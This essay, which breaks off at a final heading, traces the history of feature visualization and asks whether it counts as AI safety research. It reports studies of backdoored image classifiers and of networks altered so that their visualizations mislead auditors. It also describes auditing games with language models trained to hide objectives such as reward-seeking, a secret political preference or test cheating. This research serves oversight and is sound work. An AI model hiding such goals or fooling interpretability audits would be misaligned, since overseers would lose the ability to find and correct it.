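The paragraph on safety describes a possible future use of such displays. Researchers had begun to train AI systems with human feedback, in which people judge what a system does and training favours the behaviour they prefer. Olah and Satyanarayan pointed out that people can only correct the faults they notice. A system might discriminate so subtly that no single decision looks wrong, or make decisions whose bad consequences never occur during training.

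They suggested that people could also judge how the system reached a decision, so that it learned to make good decisions "for the right reasons". For example, a trainer might accept floppy ears, but not a leash, as the network's reason for the label "Labrador retriever".

Nearly all of their techniques are differentiable, which means a computer can calculate how changing the network's weights would alter the display. A training program could therefore use the displays directly, but it would then reward the network for looking right in them, and a network might do that without reasoning any better. Olah and Satyanarayan warned that this "may lead to the model fooling us". In a note, they mentioned the related term "cognitive steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in something that looks innocent.

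MIRI's researchers had raised a similar worry in 2016, that AI systems might manipulate their overseers. Olah and Satyanarayan also wrote that the stakes can be high when people use interpretability for safety and fairness. They ended by looking forward to "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". People worried about advanced AI often use "aligned" to describe a system that pursues what people want it to pursue.

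The article therefore has a stated safety purpose, but only for a possible later use of the method. Olah and Satyanarayan did not report training a network this way, and their experiments were about how a classifier recognizes dogs and other objects.

### What had changed in four months

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had published *Feature Visualization* in the same journal in November 2017 without mentioning safety. All three co-wrote the 2018 article with four others, and Olah wrote much of the text of both. He had not changed employers between the two, and the readers were probably much the same.

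The research had changed somewhat since the 2017 pictures, which showed what neurons respond to. The new displays connected neurons to the network's decisions. People need to see how a network reaches a decision before they can give feedback on it, so the safety argument followed more naturally from the new work.

But the project was older than the argument. Olah and Satyanarayan wrote in their list of contributions that the project began with displays Mordvintsev built in 2015, and that Olah extended this research in early 2017, months before he published *Feature Visualization*. There is no sign that Mordvintsev built the first displays with human feedback in mind.

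Conversations with safety researchers may explain more. The acknowledgements thank six people, including Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Tom Brown, for discussing "the relationship of interpretability to safety". These three co-wrote a 2017 paper on training AI systems from human preferences, which the article cites. The paragraph on feedback extends that idea from a system's behaviour to its reasoning. We don't know when the conversations took place, so they may have influenced the research or only how Olah and Satyanarayan wrote about it.

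Olah and Satyanarayan also wrote Google's post announcing the article, which appeared the same day. They began with the "psychedelic images" of 2015 and the small art movement that followed. They said they had continued the research behind DeepDream to answer "how do neural networks do what they do?" They compared their technique to an MRI scan and hoped for a deeper understanding of neural networks, but they did not mention safety, human oversight or the risk of a model fooling people.

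The same two people described the same research for Google on the same day, so the omission can't mean that they had no safety purpose in mind. They probably thought general readers would be more interested in floppy ears, or that a company blog was the wrong place for the argument. Either way, Google's announcements are poor evidence of what its researchers cared about.

### A talk at MIT

Olah's next public statement on the subject was a talk scheduled for 14 September 2018, which MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) announced in a notice titled *Interpretability and Safety* (2018).

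The abstract begins with scientific questions about what a vision network detects, how it implements its detectors, and how they fit together. It then moves to a "more practical level" and asks whether researchers could use the same techniques to:

- audit neural networks, which means inspecting them for faults or hidden aims
- find cases in which a network makes the right decision for bad reasons
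- let people give feedback on the decision process
- design better models.

The last of these was an old aim of visualization research, and the feedback idea came from the March article. Auditing was newer, although Google's 2015 post had already suggested checking what a network had learned.

The talk was part of a seminar series on human-computer interaction, hosted by Arvind Satyanarayan, by then an assistant professor at MIT, so Olah was not choosing a title to please an audience of safety researchers. His new employer may have influenced the choice, because the notice also announced that he would join OpenAI in October to start an interpretability team. He had presumably accepted the job by then and may already have been thinking about how to present his work there. But he had published the argument about feedback six months earlier, so his safety case can't have originated with the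 move.

MIT CSAIL's speaker biography for Olah's 2018 talk is an early example of his past work being described in terms of safety. It says that his five years at Google had mainly been spent on "neural network interpretability and safety". That period goes back to 2013, so it includes the summer of DeepDream. The description fits his work from 2016, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, but no known document from 2013 to 2015 supports the part about safety.

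This may just be the usual simplification of a biography, which speakers often write themselves to suit the talk. The biography names DeepDream as one of the things Olah was best known for, without calling it safety research. Still, a reader could easily conclude from the two statements together that he had made DeepDream for safety reasons.

### One project and two companies

Olah's new group at OpenAI became known as the Clarity team. In March 2019 he and Schubert, who had also moved to OpenAI, published activation atlases, which map a network's features, with Shan Carter and other researchers at Google. OpenAI and Google announced the project separately, so their presentations of the same research can be compared.

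In OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, Olah and Schubert wrote that understanding networks "isn't solely a question of scientific curiosity". They explained that people who deploy critical software can normally review its code but have much less ability to review a neural network, which makes it harder to audit networks and, when the stakes are high, to ensure that they are safe. They ended by calling the project "safety-relevant research".

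Carter (2019) announced activation atlases for Google in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. He described them as a "machine-learned alphabet for images" and hoped they would help make machine learning "more accessible and interpretable". He mentioned driverless cars only as an example of how widely people use neural networks, and did not mention safety.

Each announcement described a mistake by the network that the atlases had revealed. The network associated noodles with woks, and it seemed to confuse the red stitching on a baseball with a shark's open mouth. Olah and Schubert compared the noodle mistake to problems of fairness and bias. Carter called the baseball mistake a "shortcut" and demonstrated it by adding part of a baseball to a picture of a whale.

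The announcements came from different employers and had different writers, and either difference could explain the contrast. Olah cared about safety, and Carter is not known to have written about it. But Olah left safety out of the Google announcement he co-wrote in 2018 and included it a year later at OpenAI. Amodei, who commented on a draft of the OpenAI post, may have encouraged him to include it.

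Moving from one company to the other did not turn the work into safety research. The joint article, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), introduces the project with a scientific question: "What have these networks learned that allows them to classify images so well?"

### The four benefits

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), gave the first detailed account of Olah's safety case in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. He published it on 1 November 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for people who work on AI safety. The post explained how Olah thought interpretability could help make artificial general intelligence safe. Hubinger had discussed the text with Olah at length, but warned that it was his own interpretation.

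Hubinger listed four benefits in Olah's order of importance. He said that Olah's thoughts on the subject "haven't really been recorded previously", although each of the four had appeared in public in some form:

| Benefit | How it would help | Earlier public version |
|---|---|---|
| Catching problems by auditing | People could inspect an AI system before using it and start again if it had learned something dangerous | The notice of the MIT talk, September 2018 |
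| Deliberate design | Engineers who understood why their systems worked could better predict and avoid failures | The same notice, as a way to design better models |
| Feedback on process | Training could reward good reasoning as well as good answers | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, March 2018 |
| Microscopes instead of agents | People could learn from what an AI system knows without letting it act in the world | Olah's essay *Visualizing Representations*, January 2015 |

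In the 2015 essay, Olah compared looking at a network's internal representations to looking through a telescope, because people could learn about the data as well as the network. The passage Hubinger quotes from it doesn't mention safety. By 2019 Olah had found a safety reason for this scientific idea, which he had published before DeepDream.

Deliberate design followed a similar pattern. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus had used visualizations to improve a classifier, with the goal of reducing errors. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* attributes a further argument to Olah. He hoped that researchers who got used to understanding part of their models would start to worry about the parts they didn't understand. He compared this to building bridges. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood might not realize what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once engineers have carefully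 analysed one bridge, the lack of such an analysis for the next becomes alarming.

The same knowledge could also help people build more powerful AI sooner. Hubinger reported that Olah accepted this as a real downside but was willing to bet that the benefits would be greater. In the comments, Olah added that he expected interpretability to be useful for some time before it sped up AI development, because trial and error was still much more effective than design based on understanding.

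Auditing would work only if the AI system was not actively trying to deceive the people inspecting it. The whole safety case also depended on interpretability still working for much more capable systems. Olah believed that concepts inside networks become clearer as the networks improve, until the networks reach about human level and their concepts start to become alien to people. Hubinger noted that many people in AI safety doubted that very strong interpretability was possible.

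Hubinger's readers wanted to know whether interpretability would help with advanced AI, while earlier readers had wanted to know how networks worked. Olah wrote in the comments that in 2018 he had interviewed respected machine-learning researchers about what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all of them wanted it to show them how to improve their models. Someone writing for those researchers had good reason to emphasize better networks instead of safety.

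Olah thanked Hubinger for "a pretty accurate description of my present views". The word "present" limits his endorsement to what he believed in 2019. Hubinger did not date the arguments, and although he mentioned DeepDream and *Concrete Problems* in the same paragraph about Olah's career, he didn't say that safety had been the reason for DeepDream. By the distinctions made earlier, the post mostly explains uses for interpretability. It supports a claim about Olah's original motive only if one assumes he already held these views in 2015.

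### *Distill* and a funder concerned about AI risk

Hubinger did explain one earlier decision, the founding of *Distill*. He wrote that careers in machine learning depended on conference papers, which reviewers usually judged by whether they beat a record on some test. Olah wanted more researchers to study how models work, so he created a journal where they could get academic credit for it. In Hubinger's account, this was part of a wider change in the field that would help with AI safety.

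When the journal *Distill* launched in March 2017, its founders presented it differently. Carter and Olah (2017) began Google's announcement by arguing that science is "also about human understanding" and needs good notations, visualizations and explanations. OpenAI welcomed the launch in a shorter post, also titled *Distill*, and praised the journal's aim of communicating results well.

However, one document about a related project did mention AI risk. The Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning was a new award for clear explanations, and Open Philanthropy contributed $25,000 to it in March 2017. The grant came from its programme on "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* (2017) gives three possible benefits:

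- A culture of fully understanding machine-learning systems could make undesirable side effects less likely.
- The prize could help the funder meet researchers who think and write clearly, and who might also be willing to write about the risks of advanced AI.
- Clear explanations could make machine learning more interpretable over time, which could reduce those risks.

Open Philanthropy saw a connection between interpretability and the risks of advanced AI, but it gave the grant mainly for other reasons, adding that the third benefit "was not a major consideration".

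The first benefit closely resembles the purpose Hubinger later gave for the journal. Staff at *Distill* reviewed Open Philanthropy's page before publication, so they knew the funder thought this way. The resemblance makes it less likely that the safety reason for *Distill* was invented in 2019. But this was the funder's reasoning, and it doesn't show that Olah started the journal for the same purpose.

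The grant is even weaker evidence of why anyone made pictures of neurons. It provided a fifth of the prize's initial $125,000, and the rest came from Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, and DeepMind. According to Distill, the prize was legally separate from the journal and did not favour work published there. Open Philanthropy estimated a 60% chance that the prize would have happened at the same quality without its money. Daniel Dewey, who investigated the grant, was one of the people thanked in 2018 for conversations about interpretability and safety. Those conversations are a more direct link to the visualization work than the grant.

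### *Zoom In* and natural science

In March 2020, four months after Hubinger's post, Olah and five colleagues published *Zoom In*. All six worked at OpenAI, and Olah's safety case was already public, but the essay was not about safety. This suggests that neither his employer nor his own beliefs determined how he presented his research.

Instead, Olah and colleagues argued from the history of science. New instruments such as the microscope had allowed people to study the world at a finer level of detail, and new sciences had developed as a result. They proposed doing the same with neural networks by studying individual neurons and the weights between them. They called groups of connected features "circuits" and made three claims:

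- Features are the basic units of neural networks, and people can understand them.
- The weights between features form circuits, which people can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" modelled its three claims about neural networks on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, and pointed out that his third claim was badly wrong. Its section "Interpretability as a Natural Science" said that researchers should make claims about networks that experiments could disprove. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do.

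For "Curve Circuits", researchers tested their understanding of neurons that detect curves by setting all the weights for a curve detector by hand. The result behaved much like the original. This experiment could help someone check an AI system for hidden aims, but the paper presents it as evidence that the neurons really do detect curves.

*Zoom In* (2020) also describes where the work came from. Olah and colleagues included a DeepDream image, which they said had "sparked a great deal of excitement", and thanked Mordvintsev for the early explorations that made their research possible. They compared visualizations of networks to the first views through a microscope. They described DeepDream as the beginning of a science, not as an early attempt to make AI safe.

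Olah may have had a strategic reason to leave safety out of the essay. Hubinger had reported that Olah hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, whose experience with complicated networks of cells and proteins might help. The essay's comparisons with biology would appeal to them, and its acknowledgements thank many neuroscientists for advice. If Olah thought a larger science of neural networks would make AI safer, the omission could have served his safety aims. But he had also been fascinated by these networks for years, and someone with no safety motive could have written the same essay.

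*Zoom In* therefore makes it harder to draw conclusions from the missing safety language in *Feature Visualization*. Olah had safety reasons for his research in 2020 but left them out of a major article in a journal he had founded, and he may have done the same in 2017.

Safety researchers noticed that Olah and colleagues' essay was about science. Hubinger recommended it on the Alignment Forum because it put understanding first. In the comments on his post, one reader worried that researchers might understand 95% of a network's weights while something dangerous, such as deception, remained hidden in the other 5%. Another replied that the essay treated neural networks "as a scientific question" and did not tackle that danger directly. This second reader wrote that the work would matter for practical purposes if achieving them required understanding the network.

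## Whether feature visualization has been useful for safety

Feature visualization has a weak record of finding dangerous faults in AI systems. Its indirect contribution to safety is easier to defend, because some of the early researchers later applied their ideas to language models, which auditors now search for hidden goals.

### Predicting what a neuron responds to

If a picture shows what a neuron responds to, it should help someone predict when the neuron will be active. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with the method from the 2017 *Distill* article. For a range of channels in GoogLeNet, participants saw images that activated the channel strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

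In an experiment by Borowski and colleagues, ten participants guided by optimized images chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the images do carry information. But with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, participants reached 92% and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment, with 23 people, also favoured photographs, and people who knew about neural networks did not do significantly better than beginners.

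The task was easier than a safety auditor's, because the new photographs came from the extremes of each channel's range. Optimized images ought to be most useful for inputs that no dataset contains, but the experiment could not test this because all the new photographs came from ImageNet.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this kind of test. They replaced the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones, which reveal almost nothing about a feature, so participants' accuracy should have fallen to chance, 50%. Participants still scored 60% on one network and 53.6% on another, apparently by working out what the feature was not about and ruling out the wrong answer.

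The 82% may therefore overstate how much people understood. But the flaw doesn't explain why photographs did better. In one version of Borowski and colleagues' test, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they had much less to help them rule out answers. They still scored higher with photographs (73%) than with feature visualizations (65%).

The images have improved since then. In *VITAL* (2025), 58 people found a new method's images easier to understand than those of MACO, an earlier method. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 174 people saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and judged which would activate a neuron more. The kind of visualization they had seen beforehand affected how often they were right. Both experiments measured how well people understand a neuron, not whether they can find a fault in a model.

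In their main study, Colin and colleagues gave people an optimized image of each feature together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active. The 377 participants whose answers they analysed had to point to the feature in a new photograph or describe it. Participants were most confident about the features of a network called DINOv2, but their understanding of those features ranked last or second to last on every measure. An auditor could make the same mistake and approve a system because its features seemed clear.

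### Finding planted faults

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran a test much closer to safety work. They planted 12 trojans, faults that make a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears, in an image classifier and tested whether pictures could help people discover them. One trojan made the network tend to label photographs containing a fork "cicada". Other triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, or a change in the style of the whole image.

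"Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools" (2023) tested nine methods for finding triggers that had been deliberately planted in an image classifier. Each method generates or assembles images to provoke a chosen response from the network. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% with any single method, and none worked when the trigger was an image style.

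The results for feature visualization depended heavily on technical choices. Pictures that used the 2017 article's way of representing an image were among the least helpful. Pictures of the neuron for the wrong label, such as "cicada", were among the most helpful when a small extra network generated them. Mordvintsev, Olah and two colleagues published that technique in 2018.

Pictures of neurons inside the network, which were the main subject of the early research, helped less than pictures of the label neuron. Casper and colleagues suggested that this was because a network usually recognizes a trigger through many neurons at once, and because looking at several of them separately turns up a lot that is unrelated to the fault.

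A real auditor would have no list of eight options, and planted faults tend to be unusually strong, so real ones may be harder to find. But methods that create images have an advantage over those that highlight the important parts of an existing image, because they can suggest a trigger that nobody has thought to photograph. Casper and colleagues tried 16 highlighting methods on images that already contained a trigger, and most struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

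Casper and colleagues also observed that interpretability tools had found previously unknown faults in comparatively few cases. By 2023, eight years after DeepDream, feature visualization had still shown little practical value as a safety tool.

### Pictures that mislead

Auditing is harder if the company that built a system wants to hide something. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a company could make feature visualization display almost anything.

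They added a few artificial neurons to GoogLeNet, one of which learned to distinguish photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualization. This is easy because visualization starts from noise. Suppose the company wants to disguise a neuron that detects feathers. The added circuit passes on that neuron's activation when the input is a photograph, and the activation of a donut-detecting neuron when the input is synthetic. The auditor then sees a picture of a donut, while the network still responds to photographs of feathers.

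Geirhos and colleagues altered a network so that its feature visualizations showed the *Mona Lisa*, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Using another method, they made the visualizations of all 512 neurons in one layer of a different network nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy.

This kind of deception requires someone to change the network deliberately, so they also examined an ordinary GoogLeNet to see whether an optimized picture of a cat, for example, activates the same neurons as photographs of cats. Through about the first two-thirds of the network, optimized pictures and photographs of the same category produced activations hardly more similar than those produced by photographs of different categories. The similarity increased only in the last third. They concluded that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images, though they tested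 only pictures optimized for neurons in the final layer.

They also proved that the problem is partly unavoidable. Suppose two neurons both reach their maximum activation of 10 for the same picture of a dog and their minimum of 0 for a blank image. A photograph of a wolf might activate the first at 1 and the second at 9. Feature visualization gives identical pictures for both, so nobody can use them to tell which neuron responds to wolves. For neural networks in general, no method of interpreting these pictures can guarantee that we correctly predict even whether a new image's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

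This result is about guarantees, and people may still do well on real networks, as Borowski and colleagues' participants did. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using the pictures to explore a network and form ideas about it, but not to confirm them. They also advised against relying on the method when an outside body, such as a regulator, audits a model.

### From image networks to language models

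The image optimization technique did not transfer easily to language models. Gradient ascent changes each pixel slightly, but text is made of discrete words that can't be adjusted by small amounts. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, wrote that this had kept anyone from successfully applying the technique to language models. They adapted an adversarial attack method that replaces one word or word fragment at a time.

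*ContextBench* (2025) provides a standard set of tests for this work, and *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) improved the search for activating text. Its method beat the older attack method on 70.4% of 486 features in a small Google model. To activate both a feature for Marvel films and one for magnets, it found text containing "Stark magnet". Cardoso and colleagues still described feature visualization as "underexplored" for language models. The standard approach is to run a large collection of text through the model and see which passages activate a feature most.

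The ideas behind feature visualization spread further than the technique did:

| Stage | What researchers study | How they learn what it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization, 2017 | Neurons and channels | Optimized images, compared with photographs |
| Circuits, 2020 | Neurons and the weights between them | Optimized images, photographs, and experiments on the weights |
| Dictionary learning on language models, by 2024 | Combinations of neurons | Passages of text that activate them |
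| Auditing, since 2025 | Combinations of neurons, or whole patterns of activation | Lists of active features, or descriptions in plain language |

The second stage kept the pictures and the belief that a network contains meaningful features, and added the claim that people can understand how features connect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the *Distill* work on features and circuits as among the early efforts that laid the foundation of modern research on the mechanisms inside networks.

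Researchers also applied these ideas to language models. In 2021, 80,000 Hours interviewed Chris Olah, who had by then left OpenAI with several colleagues to help start Anthropic. In the interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said that the largest circuit his team had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Researchers later looked for circuits in language models, but they also needed a way to study far more features at once.

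Single neurons were a poor starting point because many respond to several unrelated things. Dictionary learning is a way to look for combinations of neurons instead. Suppose two neurons have activations of (3, 3) for text about cats and (3, −3) for text about cars. The first neuron's activation is the same in both cases, so both activations are needed to tell the subjects apart.

Researchers usually find these combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe a model's activations using a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. Colin and colleagues used lists of 7,680 features for most of their image networks and allowed 38 to be active for each small patch of an image. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to language models with billions of parameters.

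Vision researchers still use optimized images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes feature visualization as the usual way to understand such combinations in image networks. Researchers studying language models have mostly replaced it with searches through text, which resemble the searches through photographs that feature visualization was supposed to improve on.

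### The auditing game

The Clarity team at OpenAI also passed on a way to test whether interpretability works. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher secretly changes a network, perhaps so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat "rifle". A second researcher has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah hoped that people who could reliably win this game could also catch dangerous faults that nobody had planted.

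Samuel Marks and colleagues published a larger version in 2025, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue high scores in training instead of what its trainers wanted, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the hidden objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

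It is hard to tell from four teams which tools made the difference, and people can't play again once they know the answer. So in July 2025 Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents, which can start afresh every time. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the model's training data were "key to winning". But Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

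Evan Hubinger connects the two versions of the auditing game. He described the Clarity team's version in 2019, proposed automating such audits in 2021, and co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 work on auditing agents. The 2025 version therefore descends fairly clearly from the people who made the early feature visualizations, but its rules also let auditors question the model and search its training data.

Later tests were less favourable to interpretability. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, across 56 language models. An AI agent that could only chat with the main set of models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The most effective additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It uses a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, and doesn't look inside the model. Sparse autoencoders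 helped little overall.

Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, and in eight of 16 when a sparse autoencoder pointed it to features about regulation and criticism of government. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts.

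The agent may have been partly at fault. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder returned features about competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of following up on that clue. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tool.

Newer tools have moved even further from pictures. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested a method that describes a language model's activations in ordinary sentences. Their tests included detecting whether a misleading hint had influenced the model and whether the model had made something up without saying so. Their changes to the method improved its results and reduced its false claims, although training it for longer sometimes made it worse at auditing.

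Some interpretability researchers now judge their work mainly by such tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained why his team had turned to tasks that measure progress on safety problems in today's models. One example that influenced him was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizes when it is being tested.

### Credit for what came later

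If these audits do make AI safer, feature visualization deserves some of the credit, whatever its developers intended. How much it deserves depends on what would have happened without it. Sparse autoencoders descend separately from research on sparse coding, which Barez and colleagues trace back to 1996. They also describe researchers who inspected neurons in language networks one at a time around 2015 and found some that track quotation marks, brackets and line lengths. Someone might well have combined these two lines of research without feature visualization. The auditing game is a stronger case for credit, because we know who devised it and who continued the work.

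Contributing to later safety work isn't enough to make something safety research, because the label would then cover far too much. Barez and colleagues' history includes a 1991 study of a language network that relied on principal component analysis, a statistical method that Karl Pearson published in 1901, decades before the first electronic computers. By that standard, Pearson's work would also count as AI safety research.

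By the same reasoning, feature visualization would also count as research on making AI more powerful, which worries many safety researchers. Zeiler and Fergus used their visualizations in 2013 to build a more accurate classifier. Whether the early pictures counted as safety research, capabilities research or both would depend on which later work one considered.

A stricter rule would count earlier work only if the people who developed it further did so for safety. This would exclude Pearson and fit Olah's work after he published a safety argument in 2018. But the rule depends on what those people intended, so usefulness would no longer be the only test.

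## The arguments for calling the early work safety research, basic science or both

The early visualizations count as safety research, basic science or both, depending on whether one considers the researchers' motives, the published purposes or the work's later usefulness. People who agree on the dates can therefore describe the history differently. Since 2021, several people have presented this work as part of the history of AI safety.

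### How people have described the work since 2021

Rob Wiblin suggested that Chris Olah had been working on AI alignment, in various ways, for eight years when he interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in 2021. That would date the start of this work to 2013, two years before DeepDream and three years before Olah co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Olah neither accepted nor corrected the host's compliment. He said he did not have "a very confident take on safety" and preferred to find out by experiment how AI systems might be unsafe. Later he said he had been working on interpretability on and off for about seven years, but he did not call that work alignment research. Few guests interrupt a friendly host to correct a compliment, so we can infer little from the fact that he didn't correct this one.

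The order of Olah's next answers is more informative. When Wiblin asked what problem the research aimed to solve, Olah said he wanted to know how neural networks do things that nobody knows how to program. If an alien organism could do the same things, he said, biologists would be fighting for the right to study it. He turned to safety when Wiblin asked about the benefits of understanding networks, saying he was worried about systems that do the right thing for the wrong reasons and failures nobody has thought to test for.

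Olah (2023) gave both reasons again in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at an event held by the AI safety organization FAR AI. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a trained network, much as a programmer might recover the source code of a finished program. Olah's "spiritual North Star" was to be able to say that a model would never deliberately do a particular thing in any situation. But he ended by saying that the "most emotionally motivating" reason for him was his belief that networks are full of beautiful structure, which he admitted was perhaps only "semi-rational".

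Dario Amodei, by then the chief executive of Anthropic, put more weight on safety in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argued that people need to understand AI systems before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful, and he treated research on image networks from 2014 to 2020 as the first era of mechanistic interpretability. The early visualizations belong in that history, but that doesn't mean they were made for the sake of safety.

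The word "mechanistic" adds to the confusion. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of it. The narrower technical use requires a claim about causes, while the broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two refer to a particular cultural movement and to the whole field of interpretability.

Feature visualization fits both technical uses fairly well. Olah explained to Wiblin that everything in an optimized picture is there because it caused the neuron to fire. But making such pictures in 2009 did not make the Montréal researchers part of a movement that formed later. A history of mechanistic interpretability may include their work because of its method, but a reader could easily take that as a statement about their goals.

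Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the ambiguity to a divide between the mechanistic community and an older group of researchers who study language models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, instead describes the two communities as "united by the same goal: AI safety". This description is too simple if it includes the early visualizations, because none of the eight main papers up to 2017 gives safety as a reason for the work. Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, also put "for AI Safety" in the subtitle of their 2026 survey, although the history it gives includes research with no known connection to safety.

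### Whether it was safety research from the start

The argument that it was has three premises:

- Olah, a leading author of the early work, already cared about AI safety.
- He chose to study neural networks partly for that reason.
- Research that a leading author chose partly for the sake of safety is safety research.

The first document to show Olah's concern about AI safety dates from June 2016, so a critic can dispute the claim that he "already" cared during the summer of DeepDream, in 2015. A defender can reply that his concern probably predates the document, but can't say by how long. *Feature Visualization* came out in 2017, after the document, so the defender doesn't need this reply for that paper.

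It is harder to show that the concern affected his choice of research. Olah told Wiblin that he had first tried a topological approach, which looked at how networks bend to fit data, and then one that reduced a network's internal representations to fewer dimensions. Neither worked well for him, so he settled on the "almost stupidly simple" approach of finding out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect. Safety plays no part in this account of how he chose his method.

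A defender might answer that safety explains why Olah kept looking after those failures. He said that catching unforeseen safety problems was "a big part of my motivation" for studying networks. But he was describing his motivation in 2021, and his remarks about beauty suggest he would have kept looking anyway.

The rule about leading authors is also too broad. If Olah's motive is enough to make DeepDream safety research, the same rule makes it an art project as well, because Mike Tyka co-wrote the posts with Olah and was already making art.

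A defender could limit the rule to work that the concerned author largely shaped. This would include *Feature Visualization*, because Olah drafted most of the text, but not DeepDream, which Alexander Mordvintsev discovered before Olah heard about it. The limited rule is reasonable, but a defender who adopts it can no longer claim that the work was safety research from the start.

### Whether it was basic science with a new label

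People who think the safety purpose came later can argue as follows:

- Neither Mordvintsev nor the papers published up to 2017 gave safety as a purpose.
- Research that people do to understand something, with no safety purpose, is basic science.
- Only the description of the work changed afterwards.

A critic can point out that Olah and his co-authors listed *Inceptionism* under a safety heading in 2016, more than a year before *Feature Visualization* appeared. So they had connected the early work to safety while it was still going on. But the entry didn't include anyone's reasons for doing the research it cited.

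The definition of basic science is harder to apply, because work without a safety purpose can still have another practical purpose. Zeiler and Fergus wanted more accurate classifiers as well as understanding, and Mordvintsev may have been trying to sharpen photographs on the night he made the first DeepDream images. The evidence therefore supports "not presented as safety research" better than it supports "basic science". Still, most of the papers gave understanding as their main aim, which is a reason to call them basic science as a group, though not necessarily each one.

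The claim that only the description changed is the weakest of the three. Olah and Satyanarayan published a new argument about human feedback in 2018, and by 2019 the Clarity team was secretly altering networks to see whether colleagues could find the fault. Both were new work, and their connection to safety did not depend on relabeling.

"Relabelling" is a fairer description of what happened to DeepDream itself. Wiblin credited Olah with eight years of work on alignment, and the biography for Olah's 2018 talk at MIT listed five years of "interpretability and safety". Both periods include DeepDream. In 2020, however, Olah and his colleagues presented it as the beginning of a science. A critic can fairly complain that Olah let Wiblin's description stand and that listeners will have believed it, but that doesn't show that Olah claimed a motive he didn't have.

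### Whether it was both, or changed along the way

Early feature visualization could count as both safety research and basic science under Donald Stokes's category of use-inspired basic research. This would require evidence that the researchers sought fundamental understanding, that a practical use also guided them, and that this use was safety.

Some people would deny that pictures of the neurons in one Google network amount to fundamental understanding, but a study of one network can reveal something about many others if they share the same features and circuits. In 2021, Olah answered a version of this doubt by comparing the work to anatomy. He said that dissecting animals would be a rather boring field if every animal had completely different organs. But he and his colleagues kept finding the same features, and the same circuits connecting them, in networks with different designs and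 training data. Some of the features resembled ones neuroscientists had found in brains.

Several of the early papers had a practical aim, but it was usually to improve accuracy. That makes them use-inspired, but not safety research. There is no good defense for calling the papers up to 2017 both safety research and basic science. That description fits *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* better, because in 2018 Olah and Satyanarayan gave both scientific curiosity and human oversight as reasons for the work.

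The work may have begun as basic science and become safety research between 2015 and 2018, but the main difficulty with this view is that the text changed more than the experiments did. The 2018 displays grew out of ones Mordvintsev built in 2015, and nobody used them to train a network with human feedback. The article would still make sense without its paragraph on safety.

The auditing game is a better sign of a real change. Someone who only wanted to know how a network recognizes dogs would have little reason to sabotage it and challenge a colleague to work out what was done. But Evan Hubinger's description of the game dates from November 2019, more than a year after the safety argument appeared in *Distill*. The researchers' stated purpose had changed by March 2018, but the first clear sign of a change in what they did came later.

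### Whether the work would have been the same without concern about safety

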